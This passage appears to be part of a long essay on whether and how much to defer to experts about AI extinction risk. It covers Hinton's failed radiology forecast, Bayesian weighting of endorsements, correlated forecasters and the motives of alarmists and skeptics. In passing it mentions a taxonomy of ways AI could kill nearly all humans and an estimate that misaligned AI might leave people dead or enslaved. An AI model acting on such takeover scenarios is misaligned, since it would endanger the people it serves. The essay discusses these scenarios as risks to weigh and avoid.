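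The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, has deferred in this limited way. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that he used to worry more about climate change than about AI, but knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI. He responded by reading about the subject, so he will have lost only some time if the people who influenced him turn out to be wrong. He describes the debate as having layers, with the objections that occur to everyone at the bottom, the standard answers above them, and then the answers to those answers. He says his own earlier objections came from the bottom layer. He still doesn't argue for any particular level of risk.

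A stronger reason to defer to people who build AI is that they see unpublished results. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, relies partly on evidence that the public can't see. The journalist Jesse Singal reports in *Will AI Kill You?* that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI systems would soon be superhuman and wrote that he and his colleagues had "all witnessed the progress".

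Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, doubts that such alarm reflects secret evidence. In a New York Times column reprinted by the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026), he traces it to the rationalists, a movement that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to their first major investor, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that nobody did more than Yudkowsky to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Newport thinks people from this background assume AI will transform everything, so they would talk this way whatever their data showed.

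One way to test Newport's explanation is to look for insiders who changed their minds. The explanation fits company leaders who expected AI to transform the world before they had any models to measure. It fits METR's staff less well, since they hadn't expected AI to speed up Anthropic's progress much and then concluded that it had. Outsiders can learn more about the data from people who changed their minds when they saw it than from people whose opinions never change.

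### Hinton and the radiologists

People who distrust famous experts often cite a 2016 talk by Hinton. In remarks quoted by The New Republic, he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down, according to Fortune (2026).

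By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had about 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. In 2024 a doctor wrote in The New Republic that the shortage of radiologists was the worst in history, and that a few of the doctor's acquaintances had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

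Hinton has explained the mistake twice. In May 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnieEurope, *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*). He gave a fuller account in June 2026 (Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*). First, he had overlooked that cheaper scans lead to more scans. If AI halves the time a radiologist needs for each scan and the number of scans triples, hospitals need one and a half times as many radiologists. Second, he knew too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student with a medical degree who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only read scans.

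Both of those errors were outside neural networks, the subject Hinton knows best. The economist Joshua Gans heard the 2016 talk and found it compelling. But in their later book *Prediction Machines*, he and his coauthors listed five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, at least for a while, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. Asking what radiologists do all day helped more in predicting what would happen to their jobs than understanding the software did.

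Hinton was also too early about the software. He says AI is taking over the reading of scans much more slowly than he predicted, although he still expects it to read nearly all of them eventually.

Hinton is less likely to make the same mistake about whether AI can do AI research, because he has done that job. His views on how governments or labor markets will respond to AI are more like the radiology forecast. Critics chose that forecast because it is famous and wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often prizewinners are wrong. Hinton points out that he was only giving a lecture at a hospital when he made it.

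### Fame and the wrong kind of expertise

In July 2026 a paper on how AI might kill everyone, co-written by Jacob Tsimerman, spread widely online just as he won the Fields Medal. In *The AI Experts Who Couldn’t Predict AI*, the blogger behind Grey Enlightenment objected that the medal is irrelevant if the arguments are unconvincing. The blogger, who reads a lot of forecasts, had found that fame and credentials poorly predict forecasting ability, but admitted to having missed many things too.

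This is one reader's impression, not a count. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, subject experts clearly beat educated members of the public, so knowledge helped. But it didn't test whether the most famous experts did better than obscure ones, and nothing suggests that winning a prize for geometry makes someone a better forecaster.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans into five categories, and claim that any such event must fall into at least one. They present the scenarios as possibilities to avoid, not as forecasts. A mathematician is well qualified to check whether a classification leaves anything out, but has no special insight into which scenarios are likely.

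People disagree about Tsimerman's later move into AI safety for much the same reason. The machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared OpenAI's recruitment of Tsimerman to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. Gowers thinks mathematicians' training suits them to the work, and calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected eight million lives. Mathematicians may well be useful in AI safety without being better than anyone else at predicting AI progress.

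In *The AI Expertise Crisis*, the writer reamby makes the complaint more general. Journalists and governments ask engineers about social consequences and economists about how institutions will change, and their titles give them authority even on subjects they never studied. The main example is a 2017 forecast by the consulting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. reamby argues that PwC's economists treated AI as a tool that spreads and raises productivity, and neglected regulation, legal responsibility and professional standards. Nobody can score the forecast until 2030, so it isn't yet an example of experts being wrong, but the complaint about what the model leaves out is reasonable.

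AI researchers also have a gap in their knowledge, since predicting the future of a field is a different skill from working in it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports a large survey of them, says their familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but warns that their expertise is in AI research. Many superforecasters, by contrast, know little about AI.

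Credentials are most reliable in fields that expose mistakes quickly. A mathematician who keeps publishing false proofs soon loses the respect of other mathematicians. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so no profession has been able to test which of its members are good at predicting one.

### Yudkowsky's missing degree

If a Fields Medal shouldn't count for much, neither should the lack of a degree, though critics often write as if it does. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes an essay by Casey Mock, who says that nearly all the predictions of AI "doomers" have been wrong and likens their method to "erotic Harry Potter fan fiction". Newport mentions the shared houses, polyamory and psychedelics found among some rationalists.

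Singal, who is friendly with people in these circles, calls this the weirdo argument. He agrees that many of the people worried about AI are odd, but says this has no bearing on whether they are right. A degree would be informative if universities taught and examined the subject, but a student can earn a doctorate in machine learning without studying recursive self-improvement. Credentials also don't settle the matter because eminent computer scientists such as Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell flatly disagree about the danger.

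Yudkowsky's exchange with François Chollet shows how little a résumé can matter. Chollet had far more experience building machine learning software, but Yudkowsky was right that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence, and a reader can confirm this without knowing anything about either man.

A better criticism concerns Yudkowsky's record. According to *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a forecaster with a real record has fixed the predictions in advance, made them clear enough that everyone agrees whether they came true, attached probabilities, and made enough of them to rule out luck. The paper says Yudkowsky has several times implied that he has a great record without showing one that meets these conditions. The criticism seems fair, but most people on either side of the debate would fail the same test. Mock's statement that the doomers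 have been wrong nearly every time also fails it, since the passage Marcus quotes contains no list or count of predictions.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for working out many of the arguments early, but that is a much stronger reason to read them than to adopt his probabilities. A person can be the first to notice a danger and still exaggerate it, and may find it hard to let go of an idea after spending a career on it.

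### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky argues that a good enough argument makes credentials nearly irrelevant. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener who hears nothing else should trust the geologist far more. But if each then gives a full technical case, and the two cases are equally good and their references check out, the geologist has almost no advantage.

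The reasoning relies on a chain of causes. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is therefore a clue that good arguments exist. Someone who already has the arguments doesn't need the clue. In symbols,

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Statisticians say that the argument "screens off" the expert's belief. Similarly, if a sprinkler runs only at night, learning that it's night is evidence that the pavement is wet, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the sprinkler is on.

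The equation holds only if the listener understands the whole argument and the expert has no other grounds for the belief. Yudkowsky admits that these conditions are never fully met. Experts are more likely to know of counterevidence the argument omits, and judging whether a step is plausible may take intuitions from thirty years of practice. He accepts that such experience should count for something, though a strong argument can easily outweigh it.

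People are also bad at telling whether they have understood an argument. Someone who knows only the bottom layer of Gowers's stack may feel sure they have heard the whole case. If an expert still disagrees, that is useful evidence that more layers exist.

How well the principle works depends on the claim. A reader can check by algebra that growth accelerates in the standard model when r is above 1, so it doesn't matter who derived the result. Estimates of whether r is above 1 rely on published data, which an outsider can partly check. METR's estimate of how much AI contributed to Anthropic's speed-up relies on redacted evidence, so METR's reputation still matters a great deal in that case.

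### How much ten endorsements are worth

Probability theory gives a rough idea of how far other people's opinions should move someone. The calculation uses odds, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Each new piece of evidence then multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and an expert is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. Ten independent endorsements of this kind would double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 9, or 99%.

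Few real endorsements are independent. If one expert works out an argument and nine others only repeat it, the nine add no evidence and the probability stays at 18%. People who check an argument before repeating it fall between these extremes. Suppose a careful reader accepts the argument 80% of the time if its conclusion is true and 70% of the time if it is false, since flaws are hard to spot. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds by 8/7, and nine acceptances multiply them by about 3.3.

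| Who endorses the claim | Odds multiplied by | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 10% |
| One expert | 2 | 18% |
| Ten experts, nine of them repeating the first | 2 | 18% |
| Ten experts, nine after checking the first one's argument | 6.7 | 42% |
| Ten experts, each independently | 1,024 | 99% |

Philosophers have argued about the middle rows. Goldman warned novices against simply counting the experts on each side, because opinions that come from a common source shouldn't count separately. David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that the principle behind this warning isn't true in general. The example supports both, because a follower's agreement adds evidence only if that follower might have rejected a bad argument.

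Dependence also reduces the value of numerical forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation c, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

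independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth just under 2. Many people who write about AI risk have read the same essays and know one another, so a correlation of that size is plausible.

This is also the most useful part of Newport's column. If the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all absorbed their expectations from the rationalist movement, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. A shared source can still be right, so this doesn't count against the hypothesis. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were prominent AI researchers before the movement existed, though some of the same arguments may have persuaded them later.

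Selection can mislead people even when every expert thinks independently. In a group of 1,000 experts, 100 might sound the alarm if the danger were real and 50 if it weren't. A newspaper could find ten worried experts to quote in either case, so readers would learn almost nothing from the quotations. They need to know the proportion of experts who are worried. AI companies and safety organizations also attract people who already expect AI to transform the world, so such people are overrepresented among their staff. A survey of a broader group, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, avoids some of this selection.

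### Who gains from the alarm

Many critics think the warnings are good for business. Benthall (2026) observes in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that talk of extinction returned to the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the technology critic Paris Marx calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes the companies' products sound powerful and distracts from their ordinary harms. Newport adds that companies can escape blame for their products' harms by posing as reluctant guardians of something inevitable.

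The same formula shows how much such motives matter. If a company would announce that superintelligence is near 90% of the time when it's true and 80% of the time when it's false, the announcement raises a 10% probability only to 11%. A statement is stronger evidence if the speaker gave something up to make it, as Coxon did when he left a job at one of the world's most valuable companies. But AI companies employ thousands of people, and a few would probably resign in alarm whether or not the alarm was justified.

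Marcus makes a different charge, that people who want to slow AI down have given the companies "essentially free publicity", though he thinks most of them meant well. If he is right, their campaign backfired, but that doesn't affect whether their predictions are true.

People who say there is nothing to fear have interests too. Newport praises the moderation of Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replies that nobody has more reason than Huang to oppose a panic, since a serious effort to slow AI would hurt Nvidia's sales. Campaigners depend on alarm for donations, and Yudkowsky's institute has received many millions of dollars. Marx has a book to sell, as do Yudkowsky and his coauthor Nate Soares. Writers known for either skepticism or predictions of doom can lose readers by changing sides.

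Some people doubt the warnings because researchers give them so calmly. Wennerberg quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who estimated a perhaps 20% chance that misaligned AI would, within a year, stop people from living normally because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting damage. Wennerberg says most people who believed that would be out of their minds with fear, but he still presumes that the researchers are sincere. Tone is a poor guide to sincerity, since surgeons and soldiers also learn to discuss death calmly.

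A forecaster's motive can explain why they make a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. When the argument is public, readers can check it and ignore the forecaster's motives and credentials. Conflicts of interest matter most when the evidence is private, as in surveys of AI companies' own staff.

### Matching experts to claims

The hypothesis combines several claims, and no single career qualifies anyone to judge them all.

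| Claim | Most relevant expertise | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do AI research | Machine learning, testing of AI agents | Whether agents choose good experiments as well as running them |
| The loop sustains itself | Economics of innovation, with data from machine learning | The returns to research |
| The loop runs fast | Chip manufacturing, energy, finance | How quickly chips, power and funding can grow |
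| The rise goes far past human level | No established field, though computer science and psychology help | How much room for improvement is left |
| The result is dangerous | Computer security, biosecurity, politics, AI safety | Whether defenses and institutions would hold |

Forecasting skill helps with every row, mainly by preventing overconfidence. For the last row, Benthall suggests a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable those things are. An AI researcher may understand the hazard but know very little about how vulnerable a power grid is.

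An expert's endorsement should therefore raise the probability of only the claims the expert understands. Suppose a reader thinks the first claim is 60% likely, and Hinton's opinion raises this to 90%. If nothing else changes, the probability that all five claims are true also rises by half, for example from 4% to 6%.

The same test applies to the skeptics. Steven Pinker is an authority on human psychology, so his view that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate deserves some weight, although he learned it from studying humans. His training gives him no special insight into the returns to AI research. Williams includes him among the responsible skeptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt the speed and scale of what will follow. Williams also thinks that none of the skeptical arguments is decisive, so even the best-qualified skeptics must allow that they may be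 wrong.

Ramez Naam's estimate that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak belongs in the second row. His reputation as a futurist adds little, but the estimate hardly depends on it, because he gives his data and reasoning and readers who disagree can dispute the inputs. The economist Robin Hanson is working within his field when he predicts that AI will take decades to spread through most of the economy. His expertise helps less when he questions whether METR's index still measures progress, which is a technical question about testing.

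Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has written about the weaknesses of neural networks since 1998, so his credentials are relevant to the first and fourth rows. In summer 2025 he wrote that he saw no evidence of language models outcompeting human scientists and technologists, except in menial work such as autocompleting code. About a year later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. He also wrote in the same essay that forecasts of human-level AI within two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test". That judgment can't be scored until 2027 or 2028.
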